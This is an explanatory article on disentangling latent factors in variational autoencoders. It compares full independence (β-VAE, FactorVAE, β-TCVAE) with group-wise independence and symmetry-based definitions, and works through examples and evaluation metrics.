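# Full and partial disentanglement of latent factors in unsupervised generative models

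## Latent factors, variational autoencoders and independence

In machine learning, disentanglement means separating the properties of a dataset into different parts of a model's internal representation. It is mainly a goal for unsupervised generative models, which learn from unlabelled data, compress each observation into a few hidden numbers and can generate new observations from such numbers. Researchers have long aimed for one number per property, with all the numbers statistically independent of each other. But many properties of real data depend on each other, and researchers disagree about what to aim for instead.

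### Latent factors

In a simple example dataset, each colour image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one square on a black background. The squares differ in position, size and colour. Properties that differ between observations in this way are the latent factors of the data. They are called latent because the files contain only pixels. Each image consists of 12,288 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colour channels, but six numbers are enough to redraw it: two coordinates for the position, one number for the size, and three for the amounts of red, green and blue. A latent factor may therefore need one number or several.

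Two variables are statistically independent if the value of one carries no information about the other, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). In this collection, colour can be independent of the other factors, but size and position cannot be independent of each other if every square has to fit inside the frame. A square 10 pixels wide can have its centre anywhere from pixel 5 to pixel 59 along each axis, but a square 40 pixels wide only from pixel 20 to pixel 44, so a centre close to the edge implies a small square.

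### The variational autoencoder

Most research on disentanglement uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013). A VAE consists of two neural networks that are trained together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image x and returns a probability distribution q(z|x) over codes z, where a code is a list of values, one for each latent dimension. This distribution is usually a separate Gaussian for each dimension, so the encoder only has to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ per dimension. The decoder takes a code and returns a distribution p(x|z) over images. The prior p(z) over codes stays fixed during training and is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, with all dimensions independent. To generate a new image, one draws a code from the prior and runs the decoder on it.

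Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the training images. Computing it requires an integral over all possible codes, and with a neural network as decoder this integral has no workable formula. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that never exceeds log p(x), the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

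Here E is the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from its code. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

KL( q ‖ p ) = Σ q(z) log [ q(z) / p(z) ]

For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is asymmetric, so exchanging q and p generally changes its value.

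With Gaussians, the KL term has a closed form in which each latent dimension contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information about the images. Suppose instead that one dimension records the horizontal position of the square, and that the encoder returns μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for a certain image. This dimension then adds about 2.3 nats to the KL term. It raises the ELBO only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that, which is likely for position, since many pixels are wrong when the square is misplaced.

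The gap between the ELBO and log p(x) is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the image. Raising the ELBO therefore both improves the generative model and brings the encoder closer to that true distribution, as Kingma and Welling (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*. Gradients cannot pass through a random draw, but writing the code as z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a fixed standard Gaussian, lets them reach μ and σ through ordinary arithmetic.

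### The aggregate posterior

For any single image, the usual encoder makes the latent dimensions independent, since each has its own bell curve. Over the whole collection they may still depend on each other. The distribution that matters for this question is the aggregate posterior, the average of the encoder's output over all n images:

q(z) = (1/n) [ q(z|x₁) + q(z|x₂) + … + q(z|xₙ) ]

One can picture each image as a small cloud in the space of codes, and the aggregate posterior as all the clouds laid over one another. If one latent dimension tracks the size of the squares and another their horizontal position, the clouds for small squares spread widely and those for large squares gather near the middle, so the overall shape is a wedge. No product of a distribution over sizes and a distribution over positions has that shape, although each cloud is such a product.

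### Total correlation

The standard measure of dependence among several variables is the total correlation, which Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, trace to work by Watanabe in 1960. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its one-dimensional marginals:

TC(z) = KL( q(z₁, …, zₖ) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) ⋯ q(zₖ) )

For discrete variables, the total correlation also equals H(z₁) + … + H(zₖ) − H(z₁, …, zₖ), where H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value. It is zero exactly when all the variables are independent. For two variables, it is their mutual information, the amount of information each contains about the other.

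Three fair coins illustrate total correlation. Coins 1 and 2 agree in 90% of tosses, and coin 3 is independent of both. Recording the coins separately takes 3 bits per toss. Recording them jointly takes about 2.47 bits: 1 bit for coin 1, about 0.47 bits for whether coin 2 agrees with it, and 1 bit for coin 3. The total correlation is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

Total correlation is already present in the VAE objective. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over the dataset, splits into three parts when the prior is a product:

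average KL term = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information between images and codes, TC(z) is the total correlation of the aggregate posterior, and the sum measures how far each latent dimension departs from its prior. The KL term in an ordinary VAE therefore penalizes dependence between latent dimensions, but it also penalizes the information that the codes carry about the image.

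The codes used in practice can be dependent even when the aggregate posterior has a low total correlation. The aggregate posterior describes codes sampled from the encoder's Gaussians, whereas most applications use the mean μ as the code and discard σ. Sampling adds independent noise to each latent dimension, which can hide dependence between the means. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared the means with the samples in more than 14,000 models. For each model, they encoded 10,000 images, fitted a Gaussian to the codes and computed its total correlation. In many models, the total correlation was much higher for the means than for the samples. In some types of VAE, heavier penalties lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means.

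### Independence between groups

The coins are not all independent, but coins 1 and 2 together are independent of coin 3. This is group-wise independence. Divide the latent dimensions into groups g₁, …, gₘ. The groups are independent if the joint distribution is a product over groups, with any dependence allowed inside a group:

q(z) = q(g₁) q(g₂) ⋯ q(gₘ)

The matching measure is the between-group total correlation:

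KL( q(z) ‖ q(g₁) q(g₂) ⋯ q(gₘ) )

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it "partial correlation" in *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*, though statisticians use that name for the correlation of two variables after adjustment for others. The paper's quantity is zero for the groups {1, 2} and {3}, but 0.53 bits for the groups {1, 3} and {2}, because the second division separates the two related coins.

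The ordinary total correlation is the sum of the between-group total correlation and the total correlations within each group. With the coins divided into {1, 2} and {3}, all 0.53 bits come from within the first group. If each dimension is its own group, the within-group terms are zero and the between-group total correlation equals the ordinary one. If all dimensions form one group, the between-group total correlation is zero for any data, so a zero is informative only if the groups meet some condition, such as being irreducible (impossible to split further into independent parts).

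Comparing the members of two groups in pairs cannot establish that the groups are independent. Li and colleagues give a counterexample, which also works with coins. Let coins 1 and 2 be fair and independent, and let coin 3 show heads exactly when the other two agree. Coin 3 is then independent of coin 1 and of coin 2, but the two together determine it completely, so the between-group total correlation of {1, 2} and {3} is one bit.

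### Two meanings of "disentangled"

Locatello and colleagues observe that disentanglement has no widely accepted formal definition. Researchers often conflate two ideas. The first is that a code is disentangled if its latent dimensions are statistically independent of each other, as when Li and colleagues write of "statistically independent (disentangled) latent components". The second is that a code is disentangled if each latent dimension represents one true factor. Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018), in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, combine the two by assuming that the data come from independent factors, which different independent variables in the code should capture. A code that matches the true factors one to one satisfies both definitions if those factors are independent, but only the second if they are not.

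In the first set of coins, coins 1 and 2 agree 90% of the time. If the three coins are the true factors, a code that copies them, with one latent dimension per coin, matches the factors perfectly. But its total correlation is 0.53 bits, so its dimensions are not independent.

Another code keeps coins 1 and 3 but replaces coin 2 with a record of whether it agrees with coin 1. This code loses no information, since coin 2 can be worked out from coin 1 and the record. The chance of agreement is 90% whichever side coin 1 shows, so the three latent dimensions are independent and their total correlation is zero. But the record represents a relation between two coins, and no dimension represents coin 2 alone.

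Independence fails to guarantee a match even when the true factors are independent. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and form the code

z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2,  z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

Both z₁ and z₂ are again independent standard Gaussians, though each mixes the two factors in equal parts. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, note that this problem is familiar from linear factor analysis, where the data determine such factors only up to a rotation. Locatello and colleagues proved that similar mixtures exist for any independent factors with a density, Gaussian or not. Their result concerns identifiability, which is whether data and assumptions suffice to determine the factors.

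"Partial disentanglement" also has two meanings. Li and colleagues use it to mean group-wise independence, which a code can achieve completely. This property does not constrain the dimensions within a group, which may each represent one factor or mix several. Others use the phrase for incomplete success, where a model has separated some factors and left others mixed. A VAE that mixes the colour of the squares with their size is partially disentangled in this looser sense, even though colour and size are independent and a better model could have separated them.

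### Scores and datasets

Total correlation needs only the codes. Checking for a match requires data with known factors, and two families of scores are common.

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each true factor, the metric finds the two latent dimensions that carry the most information about it and subtracts the smaller amount from the larger. It divides this difference by the factor's entropy, so that scores run from 0 to 1, and averages the results over all factors.

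Eastwood and Williams compute their disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) scores by training a predictor to recover the true factors from the code and tabulating how much each latent dimension contributes to each prediction. Disentanglement is high when each dimension helps predict at most one factor, completeness is high when one dimension is enough to predict each factor, and informativeness is high when the predictions are accurate.

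The three DCI scores can differ sharply for the same code. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe a code in which every latent dimension is a linear mixture with equal information about every factor. A linear predictor recovers all the factors without error, so informativeness is perfect. Disentanglement is 0, the worst possible value, because a dimension's score is 1 minus the entropy of its contributions, and equal contributions have the highest entropy. Confusingly, "disentanglement" is also used for all three criteria together, as *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) acknowledges.

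Some factors need more than one latent dimension, and spreading them over several lowers completeness even when the code is as good as it can be. Eastwood and Williams trained several models on images of a teapot at varying angles. The horizontal viewing angle runs around a circle, so a single latent variable with a Gaussian prior cannot represent it accurately. The models spread the angle over several latent dimensions, some of which resembled its sine and cosine.

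MIG and DCI can also rank the same codes in opposite order, as they do with the two codes for the dependent coins. In the code that copies every coin, the dimension for coin 2 carries 1 bit about coin 2, but the dimension for coin 1 also carries 0.53 bits about it, which leaves a gap of only 0.47. The gap for coin 1 is the same, and the code's MIG is about 0.65. The code with the record of agreement has a higher MIG, about 0.84, although it has no dimension for coin 2. DCI ranks the copying code higher, because with an accurate predictor its disentanglement and completeness are both 1, while the other code scores below 1 on both. MIG therefore relies more on the factors being independent than DCI does.

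Reversals of this kind also occur in trained models. Locatello and colleagues found that MIG and DCI disentanglement are generally among the scores that agree best, but they also show two models whose codes look about equally well separated to the eye. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the other has 0.33 and 0.94. DCI is still used, including beyond VAEs. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies an extended version to interpretability methods, which look for known concepts inside trained models.

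Three image collections recur in the experiments:

- dSprites, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), contains 737,280 small images of a white square, ellipse or heart at varying sizes, orientations and positions.
- Shapes3D, which Burgess and Kim (2018) released as the *3D Shapes Dataset*, contains 480,000 rendered scenes with an object in a room, and varies the hues of floor, wall and object as well as the object's size and shape and the orientation.
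- CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, according to the TensorFlow dataset catalogue.

In dSprites and Shapes3D, every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, so the factors are independent by design. A code that copies them has a total correlation of zero, so matching the factors cannot conflict with independence. The attributes in CelebA are not guaranteed to be independent, because they occur in whatever combinations the photographs contain.

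Researchers have proposed three goals for these models. The first, full independence, requires every latent dimension to be independent of all the others and to represent one factor. This is the goal behind β-VAE (a VAE with a heavier KL term) and its successors. The second, group-wise independence, requires independence only between groups of latent dimensions and allows any dependence within a group. The third drops independence as the criterion and requires the factors to be separate in the code even where they depend on each other in the data.

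## The case for one independent dimension per factor

The oldest argument for full independence is that it removes redundancy. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that the senses recode their input so that signals share less information, and in 1989 he argued for factorial codes, in which all elements are statistically independent. Ten latent dimensions with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations, but if the dimensions are independent, 100 probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of any combination. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a training method for such codes in which one set of networks learned to predict each element from the others, while the encoder learned to make those predictions fail.

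Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) argue in *β-VAE* for one dimension per factor mainly because it lets a model recombine factors. If a code keeps shape, colour and size in separate dimensions, a model that has learned to represent small green apples can also represent small red ones and big green ones, and a classifier that relies on shape keeps working when the colour changes. One of their models generated an armchair with the round base of an office chair, although the training set contained no such chair.

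Independence also lets a user change one property of an image by adjusting one dimension and holding the others fixed. If the dimensions depend on each other, some combinations of values match nothing in the data. In the wedge-shaped code for the squares, for example, increasing the size of a square near the edge produces a code unlike any the decoder was trained on.

Finally, full independence removes the need to choose how to group the latent dimensions. Ten dimensions allow 42 possible sets of group sizes, from one group of ten to ten groups of one, and a group-wise model requires a way to choose among them. Many earlier methods also required knowing the number or nature of the factors in advance, but β-VAE does not.

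Supporters of this goal have not claimed that all real factors are independent. Higgins and colleagues assume that only some are, and they allow the dependent ones to stay entangled in a separate set of dimensions. But their training objective does not make this exception, because its prior treats all dimensions as independent. *Disentangling by Factorising* concedes that one dimension per factor leaves no room for correlations or hierarchies, and suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. The paper treats this simple case as a first milestone because no method was reliable even there.

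### Raising the weight of the KL term

β-VAE starts from a constrained problem: reconstruct the images as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a fixed limit. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for such problems, turns the limit into a price β per nat, and the quantity to maximise becomes

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

With β = 1 this is the ordinary ELBO. In the earlier example, a dimension that recorded a square's position with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 added about 2.3 nats to the KL term. At β = 4 the penalty rises to 9.2. Widening σ to 0.5 reduces it to about 3.3, but the decoder then receives only a rough position, so the best it can output is a blurred square.

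*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation of why a larger β should separate the factors. When β is large, the encoder keeps only the information that improves the reconstruction most. For small shapes on a black background this is position, since an error of a few pixels greatly increases the reconstruction error. Size, shape and rotation are worth encoding only when the code can carry more information, so different factors deserve different precision. The encoder's Gaussian has one σ per dimension, so its precision can differ only between dimensions. A code that mixed position and size equally in two dimensions could not record position more precisely than size, which favours a separate dimension for each.

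To test this, Burgess and colleagues passed the true factors of dSprites through noisy channels to a decoder and raised the total capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the channels carried only position. Size appeared at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. The experiment supports the predicted order, but it started from the true factors, so it could not show that an encoder would find them. Horizontal and vertical position received equal shares of the capacity throughout, so a difference in precision cannot explain why a model would encode them in separate dimensions.

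In the original experiments, Higgins and colleagues fixed one factor of dSprites, varied the others at random, and trained a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from the average differences between codes. β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, against 61.58% for the ordinary VAE and 73.5% for InfoGAN, another unsupervised model. DC-IGN, which learns partly from labels, scored 99.3%.

This measure turned out to be lenient. *Disentangling by Factorising* shows a β-VAE that captured position and size but not orientation, and still scored 100%, because the classifier could identify orientation as the fixed factor whenever all the others had changed. Even the successful β-VAE spread rotation over two dimensions instead of one, and these resembled a sine and a cosine.

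The best β varies widely between datasets. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for dSprites, 5 for chairs, 20 for faces and 250 for CelebA, choosing each value using labels or by inspecting images. Disentanglement rises with β and then falls, because a high β leaves the code too little capacity to represent all the factors separately. Factors that change few pixels disappear from the code first.

Burgess and colleagues tried to recover the lost detail by replacing the penalty with γ|KL − C|, where γ is a fixed weight and the target C rises slowly during training. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that hand-set schedules like this are hard to control across datasets, and uses a diffusion model to raise C automatically.

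### Penalising only the total correlation

A more selective method became possible once Chen and colleagues had split the KL term into three. The proof takes one line. For a code z drawn for an image x,

log [ q(z|x) / p(z) ] = log [ q(z|x) / q(z) ] + log [ q(z) / ∏ q(zⱼ) ] + Σ log [ q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ) ]

since the added terms cancel. Averaged over images and codes, the right-hand side gives the three parts listed earlier, in the same order. Each can have its own weight:

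E[log p(x|z)] − α I(x; z) − β TC(z) − γ Σ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

β-VAE raises all three weights together, with different side effects. A high α removes information about the image from the code, which makes reconstructions worse. In the extreme case, the encoder returns the prior for every image. The total correlation is then zero, but the code is useless, which is why *Disentangling by Factorising* calls low total correlation necessary but not sufficient.

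A high γ forces the values of each dimension into a bell curve, even for a factor such as position in dSprites, whose values are all equally common. A high β in this formula pushes the dimensions towards independence whether or not the factors are independent. Chen, Wang and Zou (2022) argue in *Break The Spell of Total Correlation in β-TCVAE* that a uniform penalty of this kind can make a small network break up dependent features that belong together, and can let one dimension of a large network absorb several independent features.

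β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, and FactorVAE, from *Disentangling by Factorising*, both add weight only to the total correlation and leave the other two parts at their ordinary strength. Their objectives are equivalent, but they estimate the total correlation differently. Exact computation is slow because the aggregate posterior of dSprites is a mixture of 737,280 Gaussians, one per image. β-TCVAE estimates it from the current batch of images, with weights that correct for the small sample.

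FactorVAE uses the density-ratio trick, which replaces the calculation with a classification task:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw a code for each. These codes come from the joint distribution q(z).
2. Shuffle the values of each dimension separately across the batch. Every dimension keeps its own distribution but loses its connection to the others, so the shuffled codes come approximately from the product ∏ q(zⱼ).
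3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to output the probability D(z) that a code is genuine and not shuffled.
4. Average log [ D(z) / (1 − D(z)) ] over the genuine codes to estimate the total correlation, and train the VAE to reduce it.

Step 4 follows from Bayes' rule. If genuine and shuffled codes are equally common, the odds that a code is genuine are q(z) / ∏ q(zⱼ), the ratio inside the total correlation.

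For the two coins that agree in 90% of tosses, two heads occur in 45% of genuine pairs but in 25% of shuffled ones, so an ideal discriminator gives them odds of 1.8. Any pair that disagrees gets odds of 0.2. The average of the base-2 logarithms is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits, which is the total correlation found earlier. FactorVAE's trained discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training.

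On dSprites, FactorVAE reached an average score of about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at the same reconstruction error. Both scores come from a stricter version of the fixed-factor test, which does not reward a model for leaving out a factor. Neither model captured shape reliably. On Shapes3D, the two models' best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was slightly lower (3515 compared with 3570).

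Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG of the methods they compared, and that models with lower total correlation tended to have higher MIG. About half of the β-TCVAE runs still scored poorly. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, which suggests that the weight on total correlation matters most.

β-TCVAE was also tested on dependent factors, using synthetic faces in which the most common combination of horizontal and vertical angles was four times as frequent as the rarest. Some runs still separated the two angles, but fewer than when the angles were independent. On CelebA, β-TCVAE found 15 recognisable attributes, but some shared a dimension, such as moustache with glasses, and smile with shadow.

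The advantage over β-VAE varies. Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin (2019), in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained both models on dSprites and picked a representative model from the better half of the runs at each setting. They measured reconstruction by average log-likelihood, so values closer to zero are better.

| β | β-VAE, MIG | β-VAE, reconstruction | β-TCVAE, MIG | β-TCVAE, reconstruction |
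|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | −21.99 | 0.14 | −21.99 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −29.40 | 0.30 | −27.15 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −33.44 | 0.43 | −33.40 |

At β = 1, both models are the ordinary VAE. At β = 2, β-TCVAE has better reconstruction and a higher MIG, but at β = 3 the two reconstruct about equally well and β-TCVAE has the lower MIG. Reconstruction worsens by more than 11 nats for both models between the first row and the last.

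### Pruned and orthogonal components

Stühmer and colleagues also object to how β-VAE separates factors. Training can close the gap between the ELBO and log p(x) by improving the encoder, or by changing the decoder until the encoder can match the true distribution of codes given the image. The usual encoder treats the dimensions as independent for each image, so training pushes the decoder towards factors that are independent given the image.

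Factors often fail this condition even when they are independent in the dataset. A grey patch in a photograph may be white paint in dim light or dark paint in bright light, so someone who learns that the light was bright can infer that the paint was dark. The decoder can remove this dependence by making the factors act on the data in orthogonal directions, so that their effects do not overlap, or by pruning a factor, so that its dimension has no effect. A larger β pulls the encoder's distributions closer to the prior and strengthens the tendency toward both solutions.

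The demonstration uses independent component analysis (ICA), which models data as a mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources. Three such sources generated two-dimensional data, and training started from the true solution. At β = 1, training kept all three components but moved them closer to right angles than the true ones. At β = 5, it pruned one component and made the other two orthogonal. The method therefore lost a source even though full independence was the correct assumption. However, this example is hard because three directions cannot all be orthogonal in two dimensions, whereas images have thousands of pixels for a handful of factors.

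The same bias can be harmless. In a linear model with Gaussian factors, rotating the components by 45 degrees left the log-likelihood at −17.82 nats but lowered the bound from −17.82 to −57.16. Training therefore settles on orthogonal components, which fit the data as well as any other rotation. Changing β did not alter their directions in this model.

A year earlier, Burgess and colleagues had described a similar pressure as an advantage, because they expected the encoder's separate σ for each dimension to align the code with the factors. The two accounts are compatible if the outcome depends on the data. A preference for orthogonal components helps to find the true factors when their effects on the image are distinct, but replaces them with orthogonal ones when those effects overlap. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE avoid the extra penalty on information, but they keep the encoder that causes the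 bias at β = 1.

### Recent work

Researchers still build on full independence. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, combine the earlier penalties in a model called bfVAE, which minimises

reconstruction error + β |KL − C| + γ TC(z)

Setting γ and C to zero gives β-VAE, and setting β = 1 and C = 0 gives FactorVAE. The paper also mentions applications from 2025, including high-resolution image reconstruction and classifying interference in satellite navigation signals.

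Lang and colleagues tested bfVAE mainly on tables of numbers. On simulated data with 15 columns and four known factors, it scored 0.99 on FactorVAE's measure, against 0.90 for FactorVAE and 0.89 for β-VAE. With 100 columns and six factors, bfVAE and FactorVAE both scored 1.00, the ordinary VAE 0.99 and β-VAE 0.77. In this second test, bfVAE scored barely higher than the ordinary VAE, which has no added penalty, although its reconstruction error was much lower than FactorVAE's (0.39 against 1.28). Some advantage for bfVAE is unsurprising, since it can be set to behave like either FactorVAE or β-VAE and has more settings to tune.

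For data without known factors, the paper introduces an index from 0 to 1 that is high when different latent dimensions affect different input features. bfVAE scored highest on CelebA, but only 0.116, and it scored 0.081 on gene-expression data from tumours. On a small table of football statistics, β-VAE scored 0.197 and bfVAE 0.132. The index suits tables better than photographs, where independent factors such as lighting and skin colour change the same pixels. Lang and colleagues suggest that the tumour score is low because genes work in overlapping modules and one gene may take part in several processes.

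β-VAE did worst on CelebA. It kept a single informative dimension, and its reconstruction error was 19.58, against 10.16 for the ordinary VAE and 11.07 for bfVAE. This fits the warning about pruning, but on the handwritten digits of MNIST β-VAE kept 14 informative dimensions, more than any other model in the comparison.

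## The case for independence between groups only

Li and colleagues argue that requiring all latent dimensions to be independent is too strict for many datasets, and that independence between groups of dimensions is often more realistic. They claim that some factors depend on each other, so a code that copies them cannot have independent dimensions. They also make the logically separate claim that some single factors need several dimensions.

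### Factors that depend on each other

The first claim rests on an example with points on a plane. If the points are spread evenly over a square, their horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent. If they fill an irregular shape such as a butterfly, the coordinates depend on each other.

The dependence between x and y can be calculated exactly for a simplified butterfly, made up of the points with x and y between −1 and 1 and |y| ≤ |x|. These points form two triangular wings that touch at the centre. Some have x close to 0 and others have y close to 1, so any product distribution that covers them all must also cover points where x is close to 0 and y is close to 1. The butterfly has no such points, because the space above its centre is empty. The closest product distribution is the product of the two marginals, which puts one point in six outside the wings. The total correlation of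 x and y is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model should represent such a location jointly, with a group of two dimensions. If each point also has a colour unrelated to its location, the colour forms a second group, independent of the first.

### Factors that need several dimensions

Colour is also their main example of a factor that needs several dimensions, because it has separate amounts of red, green and blue. A single latent dimension can only follow a curve through this three-dimensional space, for example from red to blue, so it cannot represent any colour off the curve.

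From both claims, Li and colleagues draw a distinction between a human meaning, such as "background colour", and a statistically independent group. The two can match in four ways:

- One meaning corresponds to one dimension, as full disentanglement assumes.
- One meaning corresponds to several dimensions, as with colour.
- Several meanings correspond to one dimension. If all large squares were red and all small ones blue, one dimension could record both size and colour.
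- Several meanings correspond to several dimensions that depend on each other, as with x and y in the butterfly.

The number of meanings can depend on the description. We can count x and y as two meanings or as one, "location", but the dependence between them is the same either way.

Li and colleagues suggest that in CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, women probably appear more often against warm-coloured backgrounds and men against cold ones, though they do not measure this. Gender and background warmth would then belong to the same group, and they conclude that a model cannot separate them.

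That conclusion is too strong. A code can still record the two properties in separate dimensions as long as some photographs show men against warm backgrounds, but these dimensions will depend on each other.

Li and colleagues are more cautious about what a group means. They cannot prove that the group they label "background colour" is completely independent of small changes in the face, and they doubt that any method can find a pure match between groups and meanings in real data.

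### Independent subspaces in signal processing

The idea of independent groups is older than the VAE and comes from ICA. The scale of a source is arbitrary in ICA, since doubling the source and halving its weights leaves the recorded mixtures unchanged, so the data can determine only the line along which the source contributes to them. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, therefore described ICA in terms of one-dimensional subspaces, and then allowed subspaces with more dimensions. This extension became known as independent subspace analysis (ISA).

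Cardoso illustrated the method with heartbeat recordings, which De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000) studied in more detail in *Fetal Electrocardiogram Extraction by Blind Source Subspace Separation*. They used eight electrodes on a pregnant woman's skin to record both her heart and the fetus's. At some distance, the mother's heart behaves approximately like a rotating electric dipole, so its activity is a vector with three components. The number of components for the fetal heart changes during pregnancy. The two hearts can plausibly be treated as independent sources, but nothing suggests that the components of a single heart are independent of each other.

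The method recovered three signals from the mother and two from the fetus. Principal component analysis, which only removes correlations, found two clear signals from the mother, but her other components were noisy or mixed with the fetal heartbeat. De Lathauwer and colleagues also point out that an algorithm only needs to separate the mother's subspace from the fetus's, because rotating the axes within the mother's subspace loses no medical information.

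In images, the dependence within a group can be useful. Suppose two filters respond to a striped pattern with strengths c cos φ and c sin φ, where c is the contrast and φ is the phase, which changes as the stripes shift sideways. Each response changes with the phase, but the length of the pair, √(c² cos² φ + c² sin² φ), is always c. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, grouped filters into subspaces and maximised the independence between these lengths instead of between single filters. Training on natural images produced features that are insensitive to phase and small shifts, like complex cells in the visual system.

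*Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) tested ordinary ICA on grouped data, using a linear mixture of one inseparable pair and one single component. The paper ran three ICA algorithms 100 times each. None recovered the original mixing, but two separated the pair from the single component, although the dimensions came out in a different order. A method built for full independence can therefore sometimes find groups, but its output then needs sorting.

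### Symmetry instead of probability

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), three of whom had worked on β-VAE, also arrived at multi-dimensional subspaces in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, but without using probability. Their definition starts from transformations that change one property of an object and leave the others alone, such as moving it or changing its colour. A set of transformations that can be combined and undone is called a symmetry group. This mathematical sense of "group" is unrelated to a group of latent dimensions.

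Suppose the symmetry group is a product of subgroups, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. A code is disentangled with respect to this product if it satisfies two conditions:

1. Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code. In symbols, f(g·w) = g·f(w), where w is a state of the world, g a transformation and f(w) the code.
2. The code splits into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ, and the transformations in each Gᵢ change only Zᵢ.

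The main example is an object on a grid that can take N horizontal positions, N vertical positions and N hues. The hues are arranged in a circle, and an object that leaves one side of the grid returns on the opposite side, so all three factors run in loops. Higgins and colleagues construct a code that represents each factor by a point on a circle, with two coordinates per factor and six in total. Each step in a factor rotates its own circle and leaves the other two unchanged. They also trained a capacity-controlled β-VAE on such a world. It learned one dimension per factor but did not preserve the loops, because each dimension is a straight line with two ends.

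The definition does not fix the number of dimensions in a subspace. Colour, for example, can have three dimensions (red, green and blue) or one (hue). *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) restates the definition and also leaves the number open.

Rotation in three dimensions shows why some subspaces cannot be split. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. If rotations about the three axes were separate factors in a product, the order would not matter. The definition therefore requires a single subspace for orientation, which can still be separate from the subspace for colour.

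These subspaces are "independent" in the sense that each can be transformed separately, regardless of how often their values occur together. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) contrasts this definition with the statistical one, in which the data are a transformed product of independent distributions. The two definitions can give different results for the butterfly. Horizontal and vertical movements are separate transformations, so x and y can have separate subspaces however the points are distributed. But some movements take a point outside the wings, so the first definition applies only if the empty positions count as possible states. The grid doesn't have this problem because every movement leads to another permitted position.

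The symmetry-based definition therefore supports the claim that some factors need several dimensions, but it gives no reason to group two factors merely because they depend on each other.

### Subspaces in neural networks

Several researchers brought subspaces into autoencoders at about the same time. Stühmer and colleagues (2019) used a VAE whose prior is a product over groups. Awiszus, Ackermann and Rosenhahn (2019), in *Learning Disentangled Representations via Independent Subspaces*, assigned parts of the face to separate subspaces. They argue that a single dimension may be enough for a difference in skin or hair colour, but mouths and eyes vary in too many ways for one dimension to capture. Their code has 512 dimensions for background and hair, 256 for the face, and 128 each for eyebrows, eyes and mouth.

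The network can transfer a mouth or a pair of eyes from one photograph to another and leave the rest almost unchanged. These groups came from masks that marked the five regions in each training image, not from independence. The network learned to link each subspace to one region. An additional loss trained a classifier to tell which subspace a set of values came from. This encourages the subspaces to differ, but they can still be dependent. If one always contained the values of another plus 10, a classifier could easily tell them apart, although each would determine the other.

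The results also suggest that parts of a face are not fully independent. Swaps worked best between people with similar jawlines and hairlines, and a large mouth did not quite fit a smaller face.

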